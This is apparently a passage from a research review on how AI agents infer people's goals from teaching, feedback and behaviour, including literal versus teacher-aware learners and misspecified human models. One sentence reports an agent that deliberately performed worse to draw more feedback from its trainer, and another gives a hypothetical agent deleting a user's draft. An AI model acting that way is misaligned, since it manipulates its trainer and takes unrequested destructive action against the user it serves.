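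The study did not include a learner that always expected people to plan, so it can't show whether people plan consistently enough for such a learner to work. It also had no condition in which people answered without teaching, which would have measured how much their own strategies contributed.

### Cooking with a student or an observer

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same idea in a kitchen task like the one that Fisac and colleagues used. In simulations with four possible recipes, perfectly rational people and robots that assumed perfect rationality, they cooked the right meal this often:

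| | Robot that expects teaching | Robot that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Person who teaches | 100% | 100% |
| Person who does not | 74% | 70% |

Almost all of the improvement here came from the person. If she picks ingredients that rule out the wrong recipes, even a literal robot can work out what she wants. However, this result depends on which literal robot is used for comparison. One that allowed for human mistakes reached only 75% with the same perfect teacher, so replacing it with a teacher-aware robot would have brought a large gain.

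Malik and colleagues also ran an experiment with twelve people aged 18 to 25, ten of whom had a technical background. Participants cooked virtual meals on a computer with two virtual robots. The researchers introduced the teacher-aware robot as a "student" that expected teaching and the literal robot as an "observer" that would learn by watching. The robot moved first, and the robot and the participant had two moves each. Each participant cooked four meals with each robot, choosing from two, three, four and then five possible recipes.

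The student had more correct meals across all the trials, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The two robots did about equally well with two, three or four recipes, and the student did significantly better with five. The five-recipe comparison used 24 meals, one per participant with each robot. Nine of the twelve participants found the student easier to work with, and ten preferred it.

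Telling people which robot was which may have changed both how they taught and how they rated the robots. But many said they behaved much the same way with both, and one said she chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible with either robot. If those accounts are right, the gain with five recipes came mostly from the robot's model. Malik and colleagues called the experiment very preliminary.

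### Praise, criticism and silence

People also teach by reacting to what an agent does. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes interpreting this feedback correctly as one of the agent's main challenges. Algorithms typically treat the feedback as a standard quantity in reinforcement learning, such as the reward. If praise is treated as reward, the same action should always earn the same amount of it.

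In an experiment in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), participants trained a virtual dog using a slider that ran from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats. In the first two episodes, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. Participants then tended to give acceptable behaviour positive feedback if the dog had previously behaved badly, and negative feedback if it had already behaved acceptably or well. They were rewarding improvement, so an algorithm that treated their feedback as a fixed score would draw opposite conclusions about identical behaviour. Trainers also give less feedback as an agent learns, whether because they expect more of it or because they are tired. An algorithm that counts praise as reward would wrongly interpret this as good behaviour no longer being rewarded.

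An alternative is to model when a trainer speaks up. *Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks* (2019) uses a version of a model by Loftin and colleagues. The probabilities of praise and criticism depend on the action's advantage, meaning how much better or worse it was than the agent could otherwise expect to do. Whatever probability remains belongs to silence:

P(silence | action) = 1 − P(praise | action) − P(criticism | action)

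Silence then becomes evidence too. Suppose a trainer praises 80% of good actions, criticises 20% of bad ones and otherwise says nothing. If an action was equally likely to be good or bad, her silence lowers the probability that it was good from 50% to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8), or 20%. If she instead criticised most mistakes and seldom praised anything, her silence would raise that probability. An algorithm that records silence as a reward of zero treats it the same way in both cases.

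*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that Loftin and colleagues' algorithms learned faster than ones that treated feedback as numerical reward. The algorithms differed in how they interpreted feedback, which suggests that modelling the trainer helped. With live trainers, though, the agent's behaviour also affects the teaching. The same paper describes an agent that deliberately performed worse whenever its trainer's feedback slowed. The trainer gave more feedback, but the agent ended up performing less well.

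Spoken or written reactions carry more detail than a slider. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, first recorded people teaching other people in a cooperative task, then had people teach three artificial learners. The "literal" learner extracted positive or negative sentiment about each feature of the task and used it to estimate the teacher's reward function. A "pragmatic" learner outperformed the literal one and did nearly as well as human learners. A neural network trained to infer rewards did nearly as well as the literal learner. Because people taught each learner live, the results reflect how well teacher and learner worked together, and some of the difference could come from teachers adjusting to their learner.

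More recent papers draw distinctions that a single scale from bad to good misses. *Value Internalization* (2024) argues that a learner should separate approval of something valuable in itself from approval of a means to an end. Praise for picking up a sponge, for instance, may only mean the person wants clean dishes. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that feedback may concern one action, a wrong guess about the person's goal, a general preference or the limits of acceptable help, and warns against treating these as interchangeable. Neither paper measures how much faster an agent would learn from real teachers if it drew these distinctions.

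### Learners that help people teach

In two studies from 2026, the agent uses its model of the teacher to tell her things that help her choose better examples, rather than to extract more information from each example. Losey, whose robotics group has pursued a related approach, concludes in *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans* that people teach better when a robot communicates what it has learned and where it is still uncertain, because they can then concentrate on its weak points.

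In *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), people taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. For example, red cards might go in one bin, blue cards in the other, and green cards in either. A teacher with this rule in mind tends to keep sorting red and blue cards, and may forget that the learner still has to rule out shape, number and fill.

The learner kept several models of its teacher, some with such biases, and shifted its belief towards those that best predicted her choices. After each card, it normally made one statement about what it knew or was unsure of. When it estimated that the teacher had misjudged what it knew, it added a correction. It might say that she seemed to want it to learn that the rule was about shape, but that the rule could still be about fill.

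The researchers compared this learner with two that had no model of the teacher's beliefs. Both of these also sometimes made two statements, so that the first learner would not do better simply by saying more. One made them at random moments, and the other made them when the first learner would have issued a correction, which isolates the effect of the correction's content.

Among 30 people, the corrections led teachers to choose more informative cards, measured against the best card available at that point, and the timing of the statements also helped. The effect on the number of cards was weaker. Teachers used fewer cards with the full model than with the learner that matched its timing (p below 0.044), but the overall difference among the three learners was not significant at the usual threshold (p below 0.082). Teaching time did not differ significantly. Many participants said they could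 not tell the learners apart or found them equally easy to teach, though they rated the full model's feedback as more useful. Callaghan and colleagues suspect that the task was too simple to reveal larger savings.

*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* extends the idea to a learner with several teachers. For example, a household robot might learn to set the table from different members of a family. If one person has already taught it where the mug goes, another may waste time teaching this again. In the study, people taught the learner by showing it two demonstrations and saying which was better. The learner could reply with its own pair to show what it already knew. One version of the learner summarised its average belief, while another chose the pair that would best correct what it thought the teacher believed about it.

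In simulation, a learner whose teacher always knew its current state needed about half as many rounds as one that chose its own questions. This advantage shrank when four teachers took turns, and the targeted replies restored more of it than the summaries did. A small geometric example shows why targeted replies helped more. If a teacher is absent for a lesson that rules out three quarters of the remaining possibilities, she misses two bits of information. A summary restores 0.68 bits, while a targeted reply restores both.

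The results with people were less decisive. Mirenzi and Admoni had 101 participants take turns with a simulated co-teacher. Targeted replies brought the learner's final estimate closer to the true reward function than summaries or no replies did. Because that estimate also reflects the co-teacher's lessons, the researchers also measured how much each participant's own rounds reduced the learner's regret, the value it lost by not choosing the best option. On this measure, targeted replies beat no replies but did not beat summaries. Telling people what the learner knew helped them teach, but also modeling what each person thought the learner knew had no clear additional benefit for their own teaching.

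### Short tasks with known options

The human studies of teacher-aware agents are small, and their tasks are short. Malik and colleagues had participants make only two moves per meal, and warn that people may find it harder to teach over a longer task. Their volunteers may also have understood learning algorithms better than most users would, as may the students and researchers who taught Peltola and colleagues' system. Göpfert and colleagues had the largest sample, 800 people, but did not test teacher-aware agents, since neither of their algorithms had a user model.

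In most of these tasks, the agent also began with a description of everything the person might want, such as a list of recipes or sorting rules. In Peltola and colleagues' study, the system's numerical descriptions of words were even used to define which words counted as relevant. Outside the laboratory, a person may try to teach something that the agent cannot represent. Interpreting her answers better would not solve that problem, and *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* argues that the agent must first be able to recognise it. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant faces a much larger set of possible goals than the agents in most of these tasks.

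There are also few direct replications. Each group built its own task and chose its own measure, from correct meals to the informativeness of cards, so their results cannot be combined into a single estimate of how many examples a user model saves. Mirenzi and Admoni's study is the closest thing to a follow-up. It applied the idea of correcting the teacher to preference learning instead of card sorting, but it also changed the form of the corrections and the number of teachers.

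## What happens when the agent misjudges how a person teaches?

An agent can mistake a teacher for someone who is only doing the task, or make the opposite mistake of reading ordinary behaviour as teaching. Milli and Dragan concluded that the second mistake is worse, and they base their case for literal agents on this.

### Grass or pavement

In their example, a robot watches a person walk to her destination and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. It already knows the pavement is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out treating the grass as equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and the two routes are equally good. If the grass is allowed, a literal human walks on it half the time, while a pedagogic human always does, to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

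The robot sees her on the pavement. A literal agent calculates

P(forbidden | pavement) = (1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

A teacher-aware agent assumes that a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. It therefore sets the probability that she takes the pavement when grass is allowed to 0 instead of 1/2, and its belief that grass is forbidden rises to 1.

If she is teaching, the literal agent's belief of 2/3 is weaker than it could be, but it still favors the right answer. If she is not teaching and grass is allowed, the teacher-aware agent is certain of something false. It can't correct this, because its belief that grass is allowed is now 0 and Bayes' rule can never raise a 0. If she steps onto the grass the next day, the agent can't explain it.

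One way to score the agents is to square the difference between the probability each agent gives to grass being forbidden and the truth (1 if it is forbidden, 0 if it isn't), then average over the two cases. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score the most.

| | Literal agent | Teacher-aware agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 0.06 | 0 |
| Literal human | 0.17 | 0.25 |

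### The ranking and its proof

The same order holds far beyond this example. Write U(human, agent) for the payoff that the two share. Milli and Dragan proved that in any game where both receive the same payoff,

U(pedagogic, teacher-aware) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, teacher-aware)

Each inequality takes one line to prove:

1. The teacher-aware agent is by definition the best partner for the pedagogic human, so the literal agent can't do better with her.
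2. The pedagogic human adapts her behaviour to the literal agent, so she does at least as well with it as the literal human does.
3. The literal agent is by definition the best partner for the literal human, so the teacher-aware agent can't do better with her.

The proof allows the person to teach clumsily, as long as she does no worse with a literal agent than she would have done without teaching. Its assumptions about the agents are much stronger. Each must respond perfectly to the person it models, which requires her exact choice probabilities and an accurate prior over her goals.

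The ranking implies that the literal agent has the better worst case, because both agents do worst with the literal human and the literal agent does better with her. The ranking does not show which agent does better on average. In the grass example, expecting a teacher reduces the error by 0.06 if the person is teaching and increases it by 0.08 if she is not, so the teacher-aware agent does better on average when more than 60% of people teach. The threshold would differ in other tasks. The ranking also does not cover people who are neither literal nor teaching in the way the agent expects.

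### Sixty people and eight reward functions

Milli and Dragan then tested the ranking on the coloured-tile demonstrations that 60 people had recorded for *Showing versus Doing*. The agents started by treating all eight possible reward functions as equally likely, then observed a demonstration and guessed the most probable reward function.

The teacher-aware agent's model of a teacher gave her a bonus for informing a literal agent:

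teaching reward = task reward + κ × (belief in the true reward function after the step − belief before it)

κ (kappa) sets how much the teacher cares about teaching. Earlier work had tuned the settings to match these same demonstrations, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the results.

With simulated teachers who obeyed the formula, the teacher-aware agent was more accurate than the literal one, as the ranking predicts. With people who were trying to teach, it was slightly less accurate, but not significantly so. As predicted for the two mismatched pairs, a teacher-aware agent observing people who were only doing the task did significantly worse than a literal agent observing people who were teaching. On these data, a designer had no reason to prefer the teacher-aware agent for either group of people.

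### People who teach only some of the time

Milli and Dragan hypothesized that people who try to teach are sometimes literal. They checked whether a literal or a pedagogic model better described each person. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of people who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When they simulated a population in which 70% of people taught, the teacher-aware agent's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal agent's hardly changed.

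Milli and Dragan also tried a mixture model like that of Peltola and colleagues, in which a person can switch styles from step to step and follows the pedagogic model with probability *w*. Across the whole teaching group, *w* = 0.5 fitted best. Even *w* = 0.01 and *w* = 0.99 fitted far better than either pure model, probably because people took some steps that each pure model treats as almost impossible. When every simulated person had a *w* of 0.5, the teacher-aware agent was right 97% of the time. When they instead estimated *w* separately for each person, the values varied widely, with some clustering at two levels. In simulations with these values, the agent's accuracy fell to 90%.

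This variation explains only part of the result. An accuracy of 90% would still have beaten the literal agent, so people must also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified. Milli and Dragan regard these departures as the main reason to prefer a literal agent.

Giving the teacher-aware agent the better-fitting mixture model, the obvious fix, did not improve its guesses. The fix is described as estimating how much each person teaches, but the plotted accuracies use one value of *w* for everybody. The test therefore does not show whether an agent would gain from a good estimate for each person.

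### Better predictions, worse inferences

A model that predicts people's behaviour better can still be worse for inferring their goals. Milli and Dragan prove this with nine observations of people who each have one of two goals and can take one of three routes.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with goal 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| People with goal 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model A reproduces these proportions exactly. Model B differs only for goal 2, where it swaps two probabilities, giving the middle route 2/3 and the right route 1/3. Model A predicts the routes much better and makes the data four times as probable.

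The agent has to reason in the other direction, from route to goal. Under both models, the left route proves goal 1 and the right route proves goal 2, so only the middle route is ambiguous. If the agent starts with even odds, seeing someone take the middle route keeps the probability of goal 2 at 1/2 under model A and raises it to 2/3 under model B. Goal 2 was correct for two of the three people who took that route. The probability that the agent assigns to all nine true goals together is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 12.5%, with model A and 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 14.8%, with model B.

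Model B does better here because its error happens to offset another one. Six of the nine people had goal 2, so it was wrong to start from even odds. With the correct prior of 2/3, model A reaches 14.8% and model B drops to 12.8%. The general point holds even with a correct prior, because a model can also gain predictive accuracy by capturing habits that people have whatever their goal, such as pausing before turning, and these habits don't help tell one goal from another.

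Milli and Dragan suggest fitting the model of the person for accurate inference instead of accurate prediction, but warn that this optimisation is harder. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes a related approach that skips the model of the person and trains a system to map behaviour directly to rewards. The training data is behaviour on tasks where the reward function is already known, so somebody has to supply those rewards.

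### The case for responsiveness

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer Milli and Dragan by considering how much control the person has over the outcome. They argue that a teacher-aware robot gives her more control, however accurate its model of her, because it responds more strongly to what she does. In their block-building task, because of the inference ceiling, a literal robot with a prior of 0.2 for the low shape will complete the tall one whatever she does. A teacher-aware robot that expects a near-perfect teacher completes the low shape if she places her block at the side and the tall shape if she places it on top.

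The same task can support either side of the argument. Suppose first that 20% of people want the low shape, as the robot expects. The robots then complete the right shape this often:

| | Literal robot | Teacher-aware robot |
|---|---|---|
| People who teach | 80% | 100% |
| People who do not | 80% | 60% |

The teacher-aware robot fails people who want the tall shape and happen to start at the side, which is the pattern Milli and Dragan warn about.

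If half of all people want the low shape but the robot's prior is still 0.2, the literal robot is right 50% of the time, whether or not people teach. The teacher-aware robot is right every time with people who teach and 75% of the time with people who do not, so it is better for both groups. This does not contradict the proof of the ranking, because a literal agent with the wrong prior is no longer the best partner for a literal human. In this task, the teacher-aware robot does better with both groups once more than a third of people want the low shape.

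The dispute is therefore partly about which error to expect. Milli and Dragan worry about agents that misjudge how people act, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac worry about agents that start out wrong about what people want. No human data support the second concern yet, since Lazarski and Fernández Fisac ran no tests with people. Control is also of little use to someone who doesn't know what her moves will signal to the agent. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots might even do better in this respect, if people find them easier to teach.

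Milli and Dragan's data can't settle the matter. The participants made their demonstrations for another person and never saw what a robot concluded from them, so they couldn't notice and correct a misunderstanding. A better test would pair people with live agents, some teacher-aware and some literal, start some of the agents with the wrong idea of the goal, and count how often people get what they want, both at first and after practice. Milli and Dragan's advice stands if people keep doing worse with the teacher-aware agent, but the argument from control is stronger if they soon learn which moves that agent responds to while users of the literal agent remain stuck.

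### How much error is too much?

No model of a person is exact, so a designer needs to know whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred goal. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) gave one discouraging answer and one encouraging one. They measured the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is the average of log(true probability ÷ assumed probability) over the actions the person takes. A perfect model has a divergence of 0.

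A small error in the agent's model of a person can lead it to badly misjudge what she wants. In a constructed example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Her reward depends on θ, also between 0 and 1: near 0 she likes low numbers, and near 1 she likes high ones. The agent models her as Boltzmann-rational, which is correct unless θ is below 0.001. In that case, she overrates the numbers in an interval around 1 so much that each is a billion times more likely to be picked than it otherwise would be. If the interval is a trillionth wide, she still picks a number from it less than once in a thousand choices, so the agent's model is almost perfect. But if the agent's only observation is that she picked 1, it infers that θ is close to 1 when θ is in fact close to 0.

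Hong and colleagues proved that even an arbitrarily small error in the agent's model of a person can push the squared error in the inferred reward above half of its maximum. This is possible for any task with continuous actions, any model and any set of observations. They consider the case unlikely in practice, because the person's behaviour would have to depart from the model exactly where the observations fall.

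The encouraging answer needs two assumptions. The data must single out one best reward function, and both the real behaviour and the model must be strongly log-concave. This means that, for every action, the logarithm of its probability forms a single hill as the reward parameters change, curving downwards everywhere at a rate of at least *c*. For instance, if raising the value of chocolate has led someone to prefer it to vanilla, raising it further must never make her switch back. Under these assumptions,

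average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 ÷ *c*) × average KL divergence

The average on the right covers only the situations the person encounters and only her true reward function. The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so halving the allowed error requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. If *c* is 1, a divergence of 0.02 allows a typical error of 0.2 in the parameters.

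Sensible behaviour can violate log-concavity. Hong and colleagues give the example of a 3 × 3 grid in which going up from the centre is best when a reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. A designer who relies on the bound in such a case could get a badly wrong reward function without warning.

They also derived bounds for particular biases, including short-sightedness. A short-sighted person has a lower discount factor, which is the weight she gives to a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. The bound on the divergence grows in proportion to the gap between her discount factor and the assumed one, but it can be very loose. In their grid tasks, with five actions, a top reward of 3 and an assumed factor of 0.98, the bound for a person whose factor was 0.97 would be 500, which guarantees nothing unless *c* is very large.

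### Tests on grids and a moon lander

The experiments by Hong and colleagues are therefore more informative than the size of the bounds. In three small grid worlds, simulated people headed past lava and a safer but less valuable stopping point towards a goal of unknown value. Some underestimated the chance of slipping off course, and others were short-sighted, but the agent assumed that they had neither bias. In a lunar landing game, the agent had to infer the position of the landing pad from simulated pilots who misjudged the power of their engines or had not finished learning to fly. In all these tests, small divergences between the agent's model of the person and the person's actual behaviour went with small errors in the inferred reward.

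To test this with human data, the researchers recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the agent a series of models, ranging from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation of the players. The agent's estimates of the pad's position improved as the models got closer to the imitation.

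This result looks more hopeful than that of Milli and Dragan, whose agent gained nothing from a better-fitting model. But Hong and colleagues improved their model by blending it with the behaviour it had to match, so every step made it more accurate. A designer who improves a model by guesswork can't be sure that each change will do so. The "true" human in their test was also a program, and neither the players nor the simulated people were teaching.

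### When small errors are not small

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the way Hong and colleagues measured success, because two reward functions can have almost the same parameters but lead to opposite behaviour. This can happen, for example, when one gives a tiny reward for an action and the other a tiny penalty. They also point out that most real data fit more than one reward function. Their own measure of the distance between two reward functions is 0 only if both rank every possible way of behaving in the same order.

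By this measure, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor can make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one. Suppose a person's reward function includes a loan that gives her 100 now and takes away 111.11 at the next step. If her discount factor is 0.9, the two cancel out, so the loan doesn't affect her behaviour and can't be inferred from it. At a factor of 0.91, the same loan has a net value of −1.11, and a large enough loan would outweigh everything else she cares about. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors in the assumed effects of actions. An error in β does no harm in their analysis, because it changes how consistently the person chooses but not the order of her preferences.

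These results are compatible with the encouraging ones because the two assume different ranges of possible goals. The agents in Hong and colleagues' experiments had to find a single number, such as the position of a landing pad. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, and they note that a restricted set might avoid the problem if it still contained the true one. The tolerable error therefore depends heavily on how much the agent already knows about what the person could want.

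The effect also depends on the kind of error. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies agents that are wrong about which options the person could have chosen. In its example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she never noticed the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

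Some errors about which options a person considered cancel out. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average loss is zero if the person would make the same choice from her own options as from those the robot imagines, and the robot is as likely to imagine too many options as too few. The worst cases arose when only the robot considered the best option, while the person also had options that the robot had overlooked. Her choice could then look like the worst one available, and the robot came to believe the opposite of the truth. In one simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot did not know this. A single lava-avoiding route that she had never considered was enough to give the robot a badly wrong idea of her preferences.

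Small mismatches are less worrying when the teacher and learner do cooperate. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (2018) proves that the back-and-forth reasoning between them is stable when their beliefs differ slightly. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) adds that a pair who notice the difference can repair most of the damage without starting again. Neither result helps an agent whose user is not teaching at all, because that mismatch is too large.

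### Inferring how each person teaches

Instead of choosing between a literal and a teacher-aware agent in advance, a designer can let the agent work out which kind of person it has met. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, treat the person's teaching strategy, φ (phi), as a second unknown alongside her goal:

new belief(θ, φ) ∝ old belief(θ, φ) × P(action | θ, φ)

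In one example, a robot sorts screws into short and long. A person points to one screw that she considers short, and the robot sorts the rest. In a simplified version, the screws measure 1 to 10 centimetres, and the longest short screw measures either 4 or 8 centimetres. A careful teacher always points to the longest short screw, while a casual one points to any short screw at random. At first, all four combinations of length and teacher type are equally likely.

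Suppose she points to the 4-centimetre screw. If the cut-off is 4, a careful teacher would do this with probability 1 and a casual one with probability 1/4. If the cut-off is 8, those probabilities are 0 and 1/8. The robot becomes 91% confident that the cut-off is 4 and 73% confident that she is careful. If she then points to the 2-centimetre screw, she can't be a careful teacher, and the robot's confidence in a cut-off of 4 drops to 80%, the same figure it would have reached had it known from the start that she was casual. A robot that assumed she was careful would have been certain after the first screw that the cut-off was 4, and unable to explain the second.

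In simulations with 100,000 users, the robot that inferred both unknowns made fewer sorting errors over time than robots with a fixed assumption. When 90% of users were careful but the robot started by giving each user a 50% chance of being careful, it eventually performed as well as a robot that was given each user's strategy. A robot that kept the 50% estimate throughout did worse than one that assumed every user was careful.

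Losey and O'Malley also simulated people who demonstrated routes on a grid with varying degrees of bias towards squares with high or low rewards. A robot that inferred both the bias and the reward function lost less reward than robots that assumed either extreme, even when users made random moves that the robot had not allowed for. The comparison did not include a robot that assumed no bias, which is the standard approach and would have been harder to beat. The robot had more difficulty identifying the strategies of nearly perfect users, because their different strategies produced much the same routes.

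The method also works when the robot is the teacher. In a simulation, a robot arm reached for either a cup or a plate and had to show an onlooker which. Some people understand a direct movement best, while others understand one that exaggerates the direction. A robot that did not know the person's type began with a slight exaggeration, which made some sense to both types. It then adapted, and after about five steps it taught as well as a robot that had known the type from the start. The simulation made this easy by letting the robot see exactly what the person believed after each movement, which no real robot can do.

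### Evidence from mushroom guides

All of Losey and O'Malley's users were simulated. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) responded to the risk that Milli and Dragan had identified by testing a similar remedy on human data in *How to talk so AI will learn*. Ninety-nine people acted as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. For each tourist, they chose one message from a menu, either an instruction to pick a certain mushroom or a description of how good or bad a feature such as a blue cap was. Some tourists would visit only the patch in view, and others would go on to one or three unknown patches.

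A guide tends to give instructions when she is thinking only of the patch in view, and descriptions when she is thinking further ahead. An agent that misjudges how far ahead she is thinking will therefore apply her advice too narrowly or too widely. In earlier simulations, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) found that an agent overgeneralised when it assumed the guide was thinking further ahead than she was, and did worse than an agent that took her words literally. Sumers and colleagues had their agent infer from each message both how far ahead the guide was thinking and her reward function.

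Using the 2,772 messages, the agent that inferred the guide's view earned an average of 0.94 points in future patches, against 0.79 for a literal agent. Two agents that each assumed a fixed view earned 0.83 and 0.91. An agent told how many patches the tourist would visit earned 0.93, slightly less than the one that had to infer it, which suggests that guides did not always plan for that number. When the agents then learned from experience, the literal agent accumulated 10.23 points of regret over 25 choices, and the agent that inferred the guide's view accumulated 9.55.

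In this study, unlike in Milli and Dragan's data, even the teacher-aware agents with a fixed assumption beat the literal one. They did so even though the guides departed from the model, often choosing a true description over an exaggerated one that would have steered the tourist better. The task may have favored teacher-aware agents, because everyone was openly giving advice, the menu listed every possible message, and the researchers tested the agents on the same messages they had used to choose the agents' setting for the guides' precision. The agent also inferred a guide's view separately from each message, so the study did not test whether it could learn an individual's habits over time.

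Outside such a menu, strategies are harder to list. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) identifies five among people teaching robots. Some coach the robot with constant feedback, some change its configuration, some adjust the difficulty of the task, and some leave it to learn alone. The fifth strategy depends on how well the teacher thinks the robot has mastered the task, which conflicts with Losey and O'Malley's assumption that a person's strategy is constant and unaffected by what the robot does. They suggest letting the robot gradually discount old evidence so that it can follow a change of strategy, but did not test this.

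## Can an agent learn how people err and correct for it?

Losey and O'Malley's robot could infer how a person teaches because its designers had listed the possible strategies. Nobody has a complete list of the ways people misjudge, forget and give in to temptation. An agent could instead try to learn a person's errors and goals together, but for this it needs some information beyond her behaviour, about what people want or how well they plan. The main proposals differ in the source of that information.

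### One equation, two unknowns

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Most people would conclude that she wanted to submit the paper and underestimated the work. Her behaviour also fits a student who enjoys long nights of writing, and an agent that inferred this might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

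Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put the problem in general form. They call whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour her planner, which includes all her skills and biases:

planner(reward function) = behaviour

The agent sees only the person's behaviour, not her reward function or the planner that turns it into actions. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour, even if that planner ignores the reward function, so the behaviour alone doesn't show which reward function is hers. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because this ambiguity remains even if the agent can predict everything she will do.

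Suppose a woman drinks tea at breakfast when coffee is available, water at dinner when wine is available, and wine at parties when water is available. At least four explanations fit what she does.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Tea at breakfast, water at dinner, wine at parties | She always takes what she likes best |
| Coffee at breakfast, wine at dinner, water at parties | She always takes what she likes least |
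| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed habit |
| A good night's sleep | She plans ahead, but gives in to wine at parties |

When several explanations fit equally well, the usual choice is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any such program must be able to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The top three explanations are close to this minimum because each adds only a short rule to that description. The explanation about sleep is probably longer because it also specifies which drinks were mistakes.

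Excluding the three odd explanations by hand would still leave a mirror image of the sleep explanation, in which she wants to sleep badly and her planning works in reverse. Describing this version takes little more than two extra minus signs, but an agent that acted on it would do the opposite of what she wants.

Part of this argument is informal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an agent needs "normative assumptions", assumptions about people's goals or planning that it cannot learn from observation. They note that people often agree about which of each other's choices are irrational, so people must share some such assumptions.

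Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, so the agent can't invent a separate planner for each one. The agent could still conclude that she has the opposite goals and acts against them, so they add one of two further assumptions. Either the person plans close to optimally, or the agent knows what she was trying to achieve in some of the tasks and can use those to learn how well she plans.

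### Errors that reveal goals

If the agent knows how a person errs, her errors can help it learn her goals. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that some irrational people reveal more about their goals than a perfectly rational person would.

For example, suppose someone prefers one option to another by either 1 point or 3 points. If she is perfectly rational, she always picks the better option, so her choices don't show how strong the preference is. If she is Boltzmann-rational with a β of 1, she picks it 73% of the time when the difference is 1 point and 95% of the time when it is 3, so an observer can infer the difference from how often she errs. Chan and colleagues proved that in some tasks perfectly rational behaviour carries no information about the reward function, while Boltzmann-rational choice probabilities identify it completely.

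Systematic biases can also make a person's preferences easier to infer. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into traffic, and the driver had one of four sets of preferences. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars in much the same way whatever she preferred. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. The agent initially gave each set of preferences a probability of 25%. After it watched the driver, the probability it gave to the correct set was typically 50% for a three-step planner and 44% for a five-step planner, but still 25% for a seven-step planner.

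To compare many biases, Chan and colleagues started from the standard equation for an ideal planner:

value of a situation = highest expected (reward now + γ × value of the next situation) over all actions

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor. The researchers then changed one part at a time. Lowering γ makes the simulated person short-sighted, replacing the true probabilities with more favorable ones makes her optimistic, and giving losses extra weight makes her loss-averse. The agent knew the bias and its strength, and had to identify one of 64 reward functions in each of 20 small random worlds. With enough data, every bias except the one based on loss aversion had at least one strength at which the agent learned more than from a perfectly rational person. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made the reward function harder to identify.

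The benefit depends on knowing the kind of bias. When the agent assumed that everyone was Boltzmann-rational, its inferences became much worse, and in some cases it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior belief. For example, a short-sighted walker heads for a small reward nearby because she never notices a larger one further off. An agent that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. Because she makes this mistake every time, further observations strengthen the false conclusion.

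However, the agent didn't need an exact model of the person's bias. In many cases, it did better than with the Boltzmann assumption when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better when it modelled short-sightedness with the wrong formula, using a low discount factor instead of a fixed planning horizon.

All these people were simulated, and each had a single bias. Chan and colleagues explain that researchers can't check an inferred reward function against a real person's true one. They also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they give demonstrations, but the study didn't test this.

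### Learning from tasks with known goals

Shah and colleagues had already tried to have the agent learn the bias instead of being told it. Their simulated people moved around small grids with good and bad squares, and most had a bias. One failed to foresee that she would stop at a small reward on her way to a large one. Another foresaw this and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid the temptation. An agent that assumed she planned rationally could easily conclude that she disliked the small reward.

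The method has two steps when some reward functions are known:

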